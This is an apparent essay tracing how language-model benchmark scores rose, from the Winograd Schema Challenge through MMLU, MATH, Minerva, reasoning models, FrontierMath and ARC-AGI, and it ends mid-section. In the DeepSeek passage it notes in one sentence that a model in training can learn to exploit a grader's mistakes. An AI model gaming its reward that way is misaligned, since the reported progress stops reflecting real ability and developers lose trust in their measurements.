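More training did little for agents on Montezuma's Revenge that had no special way to explore, but language models improved much more readily with scale. From about 2018, developers pretrained Transformers on growing amounts of text, and scores on many tests of language and knowledge rose with model size. Developers also changed their methods over the same period. They fine-tuned models by training them further on examples of a task, chose training text more carefully, and found better prompts. A prompt is the text a model receives before it answers, often with a few solved examples.

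### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" refers to the trophy in the first case and the suitcase in the second. A program gets one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so a shortcut such as always choosing the nearer noun works only half the time. People score about 95%.

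In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe early programs that extracted facts from a sentence and compared them with hand-written rules, knowledge bases or web searches. One wrong fact could lead to a wrong answer. Six programs entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best answered 58% of 60 pronoun questions correctly, a score that random guessing could easily match. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original sentences, 57.1%, to 2018. By November 2019 the record was 90.1%.

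Pretrained language models brought the improvement, although the first ones failed too. In 2018, programs based on BERT, Google's pretrained Transformer, did no better than always giving the most common answer on WNLI, a version of the test that asks whether one sentence follows from another. Kocijan and his collaborators turned these questions back into a choice between two nouns, which made them much easier, and fine-tuned a pretrained model on similar pronoun problems. Their program scored 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019. Another group reached 89.0% on WNLI in June, and the 90.1% in November came from a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

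Faster computers would hardly have helped the earlier programs, because their main weakness was extracting the relevant facts from the sentence. The switch to pretrained models was a change of method, and scale mattered more after that. Kocijan and colleagues mention later systems that succeeded without any supervised training on the task, so fine-tuning probably wasn't essential and only produced the result sooner.

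### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a much broader test, MMLU, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The researchers estimated that experts would score 89.8%, but this was partly guesswork because they lacked data for some of the exams.

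"Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding" tested OpenAI's GPT-3 at four sizes, giving it up to five solved examples before each question. The versions with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, while the 175-billion-parameter version scored 43.9%. Based on the three smaller models alone, a forecaster would have had no reason to expect scaling to help.

After fine-tuning on other question-answering datasets, UnifiedQA scored 43.7% on MMLU with 3 billion parameters, roughly matching a GPT-3 model 58 times its size. An 11-billion-parameter version scored 48.9%. Part of UnifiedQA's advantage over GPT-2, the older model with which Hendrycks and colleagues compared it, may come from the larger pretraining dataset of the model it was built on. *UL2* (2022) reported similar effects in models that received no solved examples. Google's T5-XXL scored 27.5%, barely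 above chance, while T0, a model fine-tuned for this kind of use, scored 36.9%, and the UL2 model scored 39.2% with 20 billion parameters.

Hendrycks and his co-authors doubted that scale would be enough. They cited an estimate that a model ten times larger needs about five times as much data, and noted that people have written far less about obscure subjects than about everyday life. They also tried specialised text, but training a small model on about 1.6 million summaries of legal cases raised its score on the professional law questions only from 32.8% to 36.1%.

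Larger versions of PaLM, a Google language model, scored much higher on MMLU's science and mathematics subjects. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of 22.0% with 8 billion parameters, 39.1% with 62 billion and 58.7% with 540 billion. Each tenfold increase in size added about 20 points. At that rate, a model more than 30 times larger than the biggest PaLM would reach 90%, although the curve would probably flatten before then.

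However, parameter count alone is a poor measure of scale. DeepMind's Chinchilla had only about 70 billion parameters but was trained on an unusually large amount of text for its size. It scored 54.9% on the same subjects, close to the largest PaLM and far above the PaLM of similar size.

In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 86.4% on all of MMLU, a few points below the expert estimate. OpenAI disclosed neither the model's size nor its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of this latest gain came from scale. The evidence up to PaLM suggests that scaling would have been enough, and that fine-tuning and better use of data reduced the compute needed.

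### MATH and the 10^35 parameters

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test that the same research group expected would be hard to solve by scaling. It contains 12,500 problems from American high-school mathematics competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. A model has to produce the exact final answer, so guessing doesn't help. The researchers gave 20 problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics got 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

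On MATH, four sizes of GPT-2, from 0.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9%. Assuming that each doubling of size would keep adding the same number of points, Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. They concluded that strong results would require new algorithms.

This estimate follows from the GPT-2 scores. A fifteenfold increase in model size raised the score by 1.5 points, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, going from 6.9% to 40% would take 26 more tenfold increases, which would bring the model from 1.5 × 10^9 parameters to about 10^35.

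The extrapolation relied on four scores between 5% and 7%. If the true curve is S-shaped, like the training curves of Khatri and colleagues, a line fitted to its flat lower end greatly overestimates the scale required. PaLM's results a year later fit this explanation. Its three sizes scored 1.5%, 4.4% and 8.8% on MATH, so the gain per tenfold increase in parameters grew from 3.4 points to 4.7. A line at the steeper rate reaches 40% at about 2 × 10^18 parameters, which is nearly 17 orders of magnitude below the original estimate but still more than four million times the size of the largest PaLM. Hendrycks and his co-authors were probably right that just enlarging the models of the time was impractical, even though their estimate was far too high.

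The MATH paper also contained an early hint that better training text would raise scores. Its experiments included pretraining models on textbook-style exercises, over 100,000 from the teaching site Khan Academy and about 5 million generated by computer. A 0.1-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 5.4%, compared with 5.2% for a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 without that training, so the exercises made up for a roughly 130-fold difference in size.

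### Chain-of-thought prompting

People usually solve competition problems in several steps, so Hendrycks and colleagues also had their 1.5-billion-parameter model write out a full solution before its answer. Accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake made the rest of the solution go wrong. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a ten-step solution correctly 35% of the time. At 97% per step, it does so 74% of the time. Writing out the steps may therefore lower a weak model's accuracy but raise a slightly better model's.

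*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a prompting method that requires no further training. An ordinary prompt contains a few questions with their answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, each example also shows the reasoning, and the model imitates the format. Eight examples were enough. One question in the paper concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 with the ordinary prompt. With the chain-of-thought prompt, it first worked out that 3 apples were left, then added 6 to get 9.

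Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than with ordinary prompts. Researchers dispute whether such thresholds are real or result from how the tests are scored. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models. On one-step problems, it made little difference or lowered scores.

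Writing out the steps also gives the model more computation per question, and Wei and colleagues tested whether this explained the gain. They prompted models to write a row of dots, as long as the equation that solves the problem, before answering. This did about as well as the ordinary prompt, as did giving the reasoning after the answer. The results suggest that the content of the steps matters, though a row of dots is usually shorter than a written solution and so uses less compute.

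Chain-of-thought prompting resembles the invented table in which a new method adds little at the old level of compute and a lot at the new level. It was easy to try, and someone could have done so years earlier, but it would have failed on the models available then.

### Minerva

In June 2022, fifteen months after the publication of MATH, Google's Minerva scored 50.3% on it, far more than participants in a 2021 forecasting contest had expected. To build Minerva, Lewkowycz and colleagues trained the three PaLM models further on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from scientific papers and mathematical web pages, keeping the formulas intact. The models then received four solved problems as a prompt and wrote step-by-step solutions.

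The last ingredient was majority voting, in which the model solves the same problem many times, with some randomness, and submits the most common final answer. This works because correct attempts agree on one answer, while wrong attempts are usually spread over many. Suppose a model finds the correct answer in 30% of its attempts and no wrong answer comes up in more than 10%. A single attempt fails 70% of the time, but in 64 attempts the correct answer should appear about 19 times and any particular wrong answer at most about 6 times.

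| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical text (Minerva) | With mathematical text and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

How much of the gain comes from model size depends on the order of the steps. Going from the smallest PaLM to the largest adds 7.3 points, but the same increase in size adds 24.9 points if mathematical text and voting are added first. The mathematical text adds 12.6 points to the smallest model and 24.8 to the largest. The table may also understate the benefit of size, because the additional training on mathematical text used only 26 billion tokens for the largest model, compared with 164 billion for the smallest.

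The mathematical text made the largest single contribution at every model size. With it, the 8-billion-parameter model beat a PaLM model more than 60 times larger. Fine-tuning on the test's own training problems helped much less, raising the small PaLM's score from 1.5% to 5.6% and not improving Minerva at all. The gain came from choosing a particular kind of text, and the amount added was modest, though it could still be called scaling because it is more data.

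Voting uses far more test-time compute, with 64 attempts per problem for the largest model and 256 for the others. The rule for choosing among the attempts also mattered. With the 62-billion-parameter model, single attempts with the same randomness were right 21.8% of the time, submitting the attempt the model rated most probable scored 23.8%, and voting scored 42.0%. Voting over 64 attempts gives 97% of the accuracy of voting over many more.

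These experiments don't isolate the effect of chain-of-thought prompting, because the models wrote step-by-step solutions in every Minerva run on MATH. The smallest Minerva's result does suggest that a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters can write useful solutions if it has trained on enough worked mathematics. The scores also overstate how reliable the solutions were. Lewkowycz and colleagues checked a sample by hand and estimated that 8% of the correct final answers came from faulty reasoning, and 30% on the hardest problems.

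Scaling PaLM alone was not a practical way to solve MATH, since it would have needed millions of times more parameters. With the same compute, the new training text improved even the smallest model, but no small model came near 50%. MATH therefore required new methods that worked better at scale. Minerva still left half of the test unsolved. In 2024, OpenAI reported scores above 90% for o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning on chains of thought.

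### Test questions in the training data

Models may have seen the questions in all three tests, or very similar ones, during training. Larger models train on more text and memorise more of it, so memorisation could make scores rise with size.

For MMLU, Hendrycks and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 did better in subjects whose questions it found more predictable, as would be expected if it had memorised them. It tended to do worse in those subjects, with correlations of −0.43 and −0.56 depending on the prompt. They also noted that most of the questions came from documents with the answers on a separate page. But they checked only GPT-3, and developers trained later models after the test had appeared online.

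Lewkowycz and colleagues checked in three ways whether Minerva had memorised its answers. They took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had solved with the most confidence, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training data, and found none. They also changed the wording or numbers in 20 solved problems, and accuracy showed no clear drop. Finally, they discarded Minerva's solutions that resembled the official ones, and the voting score hardly changed. Twenty problems is a small sample and the search covered only part of the training text, but a large effect from memorisation would probably have shown up.

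The evidence is worse for the Winograd Schema Challenge. Kocijan and colleagues report that 37 of the 273 standard sentences can be solved by simple word association, such as one that asks whether a fallen tree or a damaged roof needs to be "repaired". They also cite Elazar and colleagues, who attributed much of the apparent progress to lax scoring, leftover clues in the sentences and leaks from training data. Existing models scored significantly lower when these researchers corrected for all three. Kocijan and his co-authors, two of whom helped develop the test, concluded that solving it had never required general common sense.

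Sakaguchi and colleagues rebuilt the test on a larger scale in *WinoGrande* (2019). Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 sentences, and a filter then removed the easy ones. According to *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020), the filter trained many simple classifiers on RoBERTa's internal representation of the sentences and discarded those that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, leaving 12,282. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that people scored 94% on the new test. The best model at the time scored 79.1%, compared with over 90% on the original.

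This drop of more than ten points reflects more than leakage, because the filter removed the sentences that were easiest for a model like RoBERTa. Kocijan and colleagues also argue that many of the crowd workers' sentences break the rules for a Winograd schema. Still, a model that had only memorised the original sentences would have scored close to 50% on the new ones.

Scores on WinoGrande then rose with scale again. Meta's LLaMA 2 scored 69.2% with 7 billion parameters and 80.2% with 70 billion, and GPT-4 reached 87.5% in 2023. Size wasn't the only factor here either, since Google's Gemma 2 scored 83.7% with only 27 billion parameters. WinoGrande's sentences have been public since 2019, so the newer models may have been trained on them too.

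## GPQA, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam: the effect of reinforcement learning on reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. Earlier models already wrote out their steps, because of chain-of-thought prompting or, in Minerva's case, training on mathematical text, but their training never rewarded steps for ending in a correct answer. GPQA, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, all harder than MATH, together cover the time before and after this change.

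### The three sets

GPQA appeared in November 2023. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search wouldn't reveal the answer. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from other fields scored 34% despite spending more than half an hour on each question with web access. Specialists in the field scored 65%, or 74% after excluding questions they later judged to be flawed. Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Guessing scores 25%, and GPT-4 scored 39%.

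FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It began with about 300 problems in three tiers of difficulty, and Epoch added a fourth tier of 50 harder ones in July 2025. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer checks the answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports how long specialists take instead of a human score. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days.

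Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of subjects. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues report testing every proposed question on leading models and rejecting those the models answered correctly. This selection partly explains the low initial scores. The human baseline is weak because *ReThinker* (2026) puts the average of human experts above 90% without giving a source, and no single person is an expert in all the subjects.

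None of these benchmarks has challenged AI for as long as Go did. A model outscored the experts on GPQA Diamond less than a year after its release. The benchmarks are still useful here because scores on them rose sharply soon after developers changed the training method.

### From GPT-4o to o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, its main model at the time, which was not trained to reason through reinforcement learning. It also reports scores for majority voting over 64 attempts. AIME is a competition for strong American high-school students.

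| Test | GPT-4o, one attempt | GPT-4o, 64 attempts | o1, one attempt | o1, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 56.1% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| – physics | 59.5% | 68.6% | 92.8% | 94.2% |
| – chemistry | 40.2% | 43.0% | 64.7% | 65.6% |
| – biology | 61.6% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 74.4% | 83.3% |

The second column is a rough test of whether more test-time compute alone would have let the old model match o1. Voting over 64 attempts closed about a fifth of the gap on GPQA Diamond and about a sixteenth on AIME. Voting is only one way to use extra compute, but it had helped Minerva a great deal.

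The gains also differed by subject. Scores rose by 33 points in physics, where many questions require a long derivation, but by less than 8 in biology, which probably depends more on knowing facts.

OpenAI also recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news article quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, so o1 was the first language model to beat such a group. In the same article, the chemist Andrew White said observers had been disappointed by how little chatbots had improved at scientific tasks in the year and a half since GPT-4. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, according to Willison (2024), *Live blog*, and also improved greatly on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1.

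### How the training works

OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest version, R1-Zero, starts from a pretrained model called DeepSeek-V3-Base and uses no human examples of reasoning. Each training step has four parts:

1. **Sampling.** The model receives 32 questions in mathematics, programming or logic and writes 16 answers to each, with some randomness. The prompt tells it to reason first and then answer.
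2. **Checking.** A program compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward, and so does following the required format. The reward ignores the content of the reasoning.
3. **Comparing.** Each answer's reward r is compared with the other rewards for the same question: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. **Updating.** Training adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. Two limits keep each change small. One caps the effect of any answer whose probability has already shifted a lot, and the other penalises the model for drifting from a recent copy of itself.

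Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, leaving the format reward aside. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage A of 1.73 and each wrong one has A = −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its A is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

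The last case explains why this method depends on good pretraining. If a model solves a question in 1% of its attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15% chance of containing at least one success. If it solves the question in 0.1% of its attempts, the chance is 1.6%. DeepSeek-V3-Base solved 15.6% of the AIME problems from 2024 before reinforcement learning began. The same procedure would have had far less to reward in GPT-2, which rarely solved even the easier MATH problems.

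Mathematics suits reinforcement learning because answers are right or wrong, as Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* (2026) also notes. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to grade reasoning tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 of these steps and wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% for single attempts, and voting over 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. The answers grew steadily longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and answer length jumped. Some of the gain therefore came from more test-time compute, which the model had learned to use productively.

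The extra training compute was probably small. Even if every answer had reached the length limit, R1-Zero would have generated about 210 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion, roughly 70 times as many. Generating a token and then learning from it takes more compute than pretraining on one, but nowhere near 70 times as much. This is good evidence on the same-compute check, at least for training, because the pretrained model stayed the same and a comparatively small extra stage multiplied its AIME score by five.

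R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read. DeepSeek first trained R1, the version meant for general use, on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning and added rewards for helpfulness, safety and sticking to one language.

Other developers soon built similar models. By December 2024, Willison could list reasoning models from Alibaba's Qwen team, DeepSeek and Google. This makes it unlikely that o1's gains came from an undisclosed advantage in OpenAI's computing power or data.

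### What more pretraining achieved: GPT-4.5

OpenAI also tried scaling without the new method. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was its largest model at the time and was not trained with reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's.

| Model | Reasoning RL | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
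|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 50.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 71.4% | 36.7% |
| o1 | Yes | 77.3% | 74.4% |

On GPQA, GPT-4.5 closed more than three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4o and o1. If each tenfold increase in pretraining compute kept adding the same number of points, a model with only about twice GPT-4.5's compute would have matched o1. Scaling pretraining would probably have solved GPQA within a few years, and reinforcement learning solved it sooner.

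On AIME, GPT-4.5 closed only about two-fifths of the gap to o1. On the same assumption, matching o1 would have taken roughly 24 times GPT-4.5's compute, or more than two further years at the growth rate of 4.1-fold a year cited earlier. Both estimates are crude because each rests on two models, GPT-4o probably used somewhat different compute from GPT-4, and OpenAI improved more than the amount of pretraining between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The comparison with o1 also doesn't control for compute, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much o1 used in training or per answer.

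Still, the contrast between the tests fits the subject scores in the o1 results. More pretraining helped most when a model needed more knowledge, while reinforcement learning helped most when it had to carry out many steps without a mistake.

### o3 on FrontierMath: 25% or 10%

Earlier models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini scored under 2% on FrontierMath, but in December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% (Meyer, 2025, *'Manipulative and disgraceful': OpenAI's critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*).

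In April 2025 Epoch tested the o3 that OpenAI had just released to the public and found a score of about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* describes. Several differences could explain the gap:

- **Compute per answer.** OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said at the announcement that the figure of over 25% came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", as Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes him. The public version used less compute.
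- **The harness.** In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the institute suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful setup around the model.
- **The problems.** OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, the results OpenAI published in December also included a lower figure that matched Epoch's, so its claim was not simply false. The headline figure was the best score OpenAI could get.

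The gap changes the size of the jump, but o3 still scored at least five times as high as the earlier models under Epoch's conditions. The further step from 10% to 25% may have come largely from more compute per answer and a better harness, so it would be a mistake to attribute all of it to reinforcement learning. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, and that Epoch's own results differed there too.

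### OpenAI's access to the problems

A month after the o3 announcement, mathematicians who had written problems for FrontierMath learned that OpenAI had paid for them. Meyer reports that an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not been told about the funding. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing it earlier.

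Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was still completing. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Epoch concedes that its contract would have let it tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

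Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" and asked how much OpenAI had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Fortune's question about this when Meyer's article appeared.

Nobody outside OpenAI can settle what happened with o3 in December 2024. Later results offer an indirect test, because a model that had trained on the solutions should do better on the problems OpenAI could see. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these scores for GPT-5.4 Pro:

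| Problems | OpenAI has the solutions | Epoch holds them out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

The differences point in opposite directions, and neither is statistically significant. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs. Five of them were among the 20 held-out problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*. These checks can't rule out that access gave OpenAI's models a small advantage, or gave o3 a large one. But models from Anthropic, which had no access, later scored higher on FrontierMath than OpenAI's models of the time, so access isn't needed to explain the rise in scores.

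### A second jump or steady growth

Scores on FrontierMath's first three tiers kept rising after o3. Scientific American reports that o4-mini solved around 20% of the problems by April 2025. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that GPT-5 led with 24.8% that September. Gemini 3 Pro reached 38% on Epoch's later test, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50%.

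Tier 4 shows the later rise best because its scores started near zero when reasoning models were already common. Percentages flatten out near 0% and 100%, so the last column gives the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)) for a score p. On this scale 50% is zero, and a rise from 10% to 20% is the same size as a rise from 80% to 90%.

| Date | System | Problem set | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | Original | 6% | −2.7 |
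| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | −1.9 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% | −1.5 |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% | −0.5 |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | Original | 48% | −0.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 88% | 2.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | 3.7 |

The July 2025 figure comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market that opened on the day of the launch. On the original set, the score rose from 6% to 48% in ten months. This still looks like steady growth, because the log-odds rose by about 2.6, or a quarter of a point a month, with no obvious break.

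Then the log-odds rose by 2.1 in about a month, but the problems had changed in the meantime. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7 because of errors, so some of the problems that earlier systems had "failed" probably had wrong answers in the key. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on the corrected set. That is far above the 48% record of a few weeks earlier, which suggests that the corrections account for much of the apparent jump.

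The final rise, from 88% to 97.6%, is faster than the earlier trend but comes from only four problems. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public, which leaves 41 for testing. Fable 5 solved 36 of these and Astra solved 40. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's announcement first gave Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8%, then 78%, and finally 83%. Those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 solved problems. About a week later, Astra solved the one Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

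Part of the steady growth came from more test-time compute. Epoch raised the limit per problem tenfold, to a million tokens, in November 2025 because models kept reaching the old limit. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Google's system had no limit on tokens or model calls. The system is also a set of tools and agents built around a model, so its 48% isn't directly comparable with the scores of single models.

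Repeated attempts would not have been enough, however. For *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times and counted a problem as solved if any run got it right. The share solved was levelling off below 50%. All the models Epoch had tested had together solved 57%, and Epoch guessed that they would stay below 70% no matter how many times they were run. Fable 5 later scored 87% on the corrected first three tiers. Some of the difference again comes from the corrections, but the rest must have come from better models.

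It is unclear what made those models better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) credits advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment without saying how much each contributed. The evidence is consistent with developers finding a single new method and scaling it for two years, but the companies may also have made further changes of method that they haven't disclosed.

### Humanity's Last Exam lags behind

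Most models scored below 10% on Humanity's Last Exam when it appeared in January 2025. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, scored about 25%, and by September 2026 the best score was near 61%. Since Grok 4, the log-odds of the best score have risen by about 0.1 a month, less than half the rate on FrontierMath Tier 4's original problems.

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam may rise more slowly because it depends more on specialised knowledge. *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on the company blog noze, notes that Astra comes last on this exam in the same OpenAI tables in which it leads on FrontierMath. If this pattern holds up, it matches o1's small gain in biology in 2024. Mistakes in the answer key could also hold scores down, as they did on FrontierMath.

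Testers have already begun to replace all three sets. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, lists GPQA Diamond and the full Humanity's Last Exam as legacy tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*. It now uses 1,000 questions from the exam, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, by Burnham, introduces a test of 68 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The test has no human reference score because all the problems were still unsolved in August 2026.

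## ARC-AGI-1: program search, test-time training and reasoning models

A careful person can solve the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 without special knowledge, unlike the questions in GPQA, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, which are hard for people too. Yet AI systems failed to solve the benchmark for five years. The computer scientist François Chollet published it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each of its 1,000 tasks shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which one hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one easy task, yellow cells appear at the four corners of every red cell, orange cells appear on the four sides of every blue cell, and nothing is added around cells of other colours.

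The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and a solver has two attempts to get every cell right. The tasks require only ideas that children acquire by about the age of four, such as objects, counting and simple shapes (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*). Every task follows a different rule, so nobody can prepare for a particular task in advance. Two people who tried the 100 private tasks scored 97% and 98%, but *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) cites an average human score of 60.2% on the 400 public evaluation tasks.

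The table shows how the record rose, but its scores come from different test sets. Competition entries run offline on the 100 private tasks. Models that run on a company's own servers are tested on 100 "semi-private" tasks instead, because the company could record the questions.

| Date | System | Approach | Test set | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Direct prompting | Public | 0% |
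| 2020 | icecuber | Brute-force program search | Private | 20% |
| End of 2023 | MindsAI | Early test-time training | Private | 33% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Direct prompting | Semi-private | 5% |
| November 2024 | MindsAI | Test-time training | Private | 55.5% |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | Reasoning model | Semi-private | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | Reasoning model | Semi-private | 87.5% |

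Chollet and his co-authors attribute the years of slow progress to the field's preoccupation with making models bigger. Lack of effort probably also contributed. The 2020 competition offered $20,000 in prizes. In 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs the competition, offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%, and 1,430 teams submitted 17,789 entries. The record rose by more than 20 points during the five-month competition. The test has only 100 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points, and small differences between entries mean little.

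### Searching for programs

Until 2024, the leading entries looked for a short program that reproduces the examples. A programmer first writes a small language of grid operations, such as flipping, cropping or recolouring. The 2020 winner, who used the name icecuber, then searched roughly as follows:

1. Apply every operation to the example inputs, or to pieces of them.
2. Apply the operations again to the results, which builds up a growing graph of intermediate grids.
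3. Stop when some chain of operations produces every example output.
4. Run the same chain on the test input.

The number of possible programs grows very fast with their length. In a language of 100 operations, there are a million programs with three steps and a trillion with six. A computer a thousand times faster would reach programs only about one and a half steps longer, whereas in chess a thousandfold speedup adds nearly four levels of search.

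Still, brute force could solve more tasks than the 20% record suggests. Chollet and colleagues found that 49% of the private tasks were solved by at least one team in 2020, and all of these teams used some form of program search. They conclude that brute force could have scored 49% that year. That estimate is slightly high, because a combined entry would have had to choose two answers for each task from all the teams' answers without knowing which were right. By 2024, after programmers had improved the languages used in the search, the best single brute-force entry scored 40%.

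Language models offered a way to guide the search. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt replaced the hand-made language with Python and had GPT-4o write thousands of programs per task based on the examples. A computer ran each program on the example inputs and compared the results with the example outputs. GPT-4o then revised the most promising programs that failed.

This method scored 43% with 2,048 programs per task, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The same model scored 5% when asked directly for the answer. Greenblatt also found that accuracy rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of programs doubled.

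### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training updates the model's weights on each puzzle before it answers. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, of the team MindsAI, began applying it to ARC in 2023. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, describe the procedure. Their model had already trained on a large number of artificial ARC-style puzzles. For each new task, it does the following:

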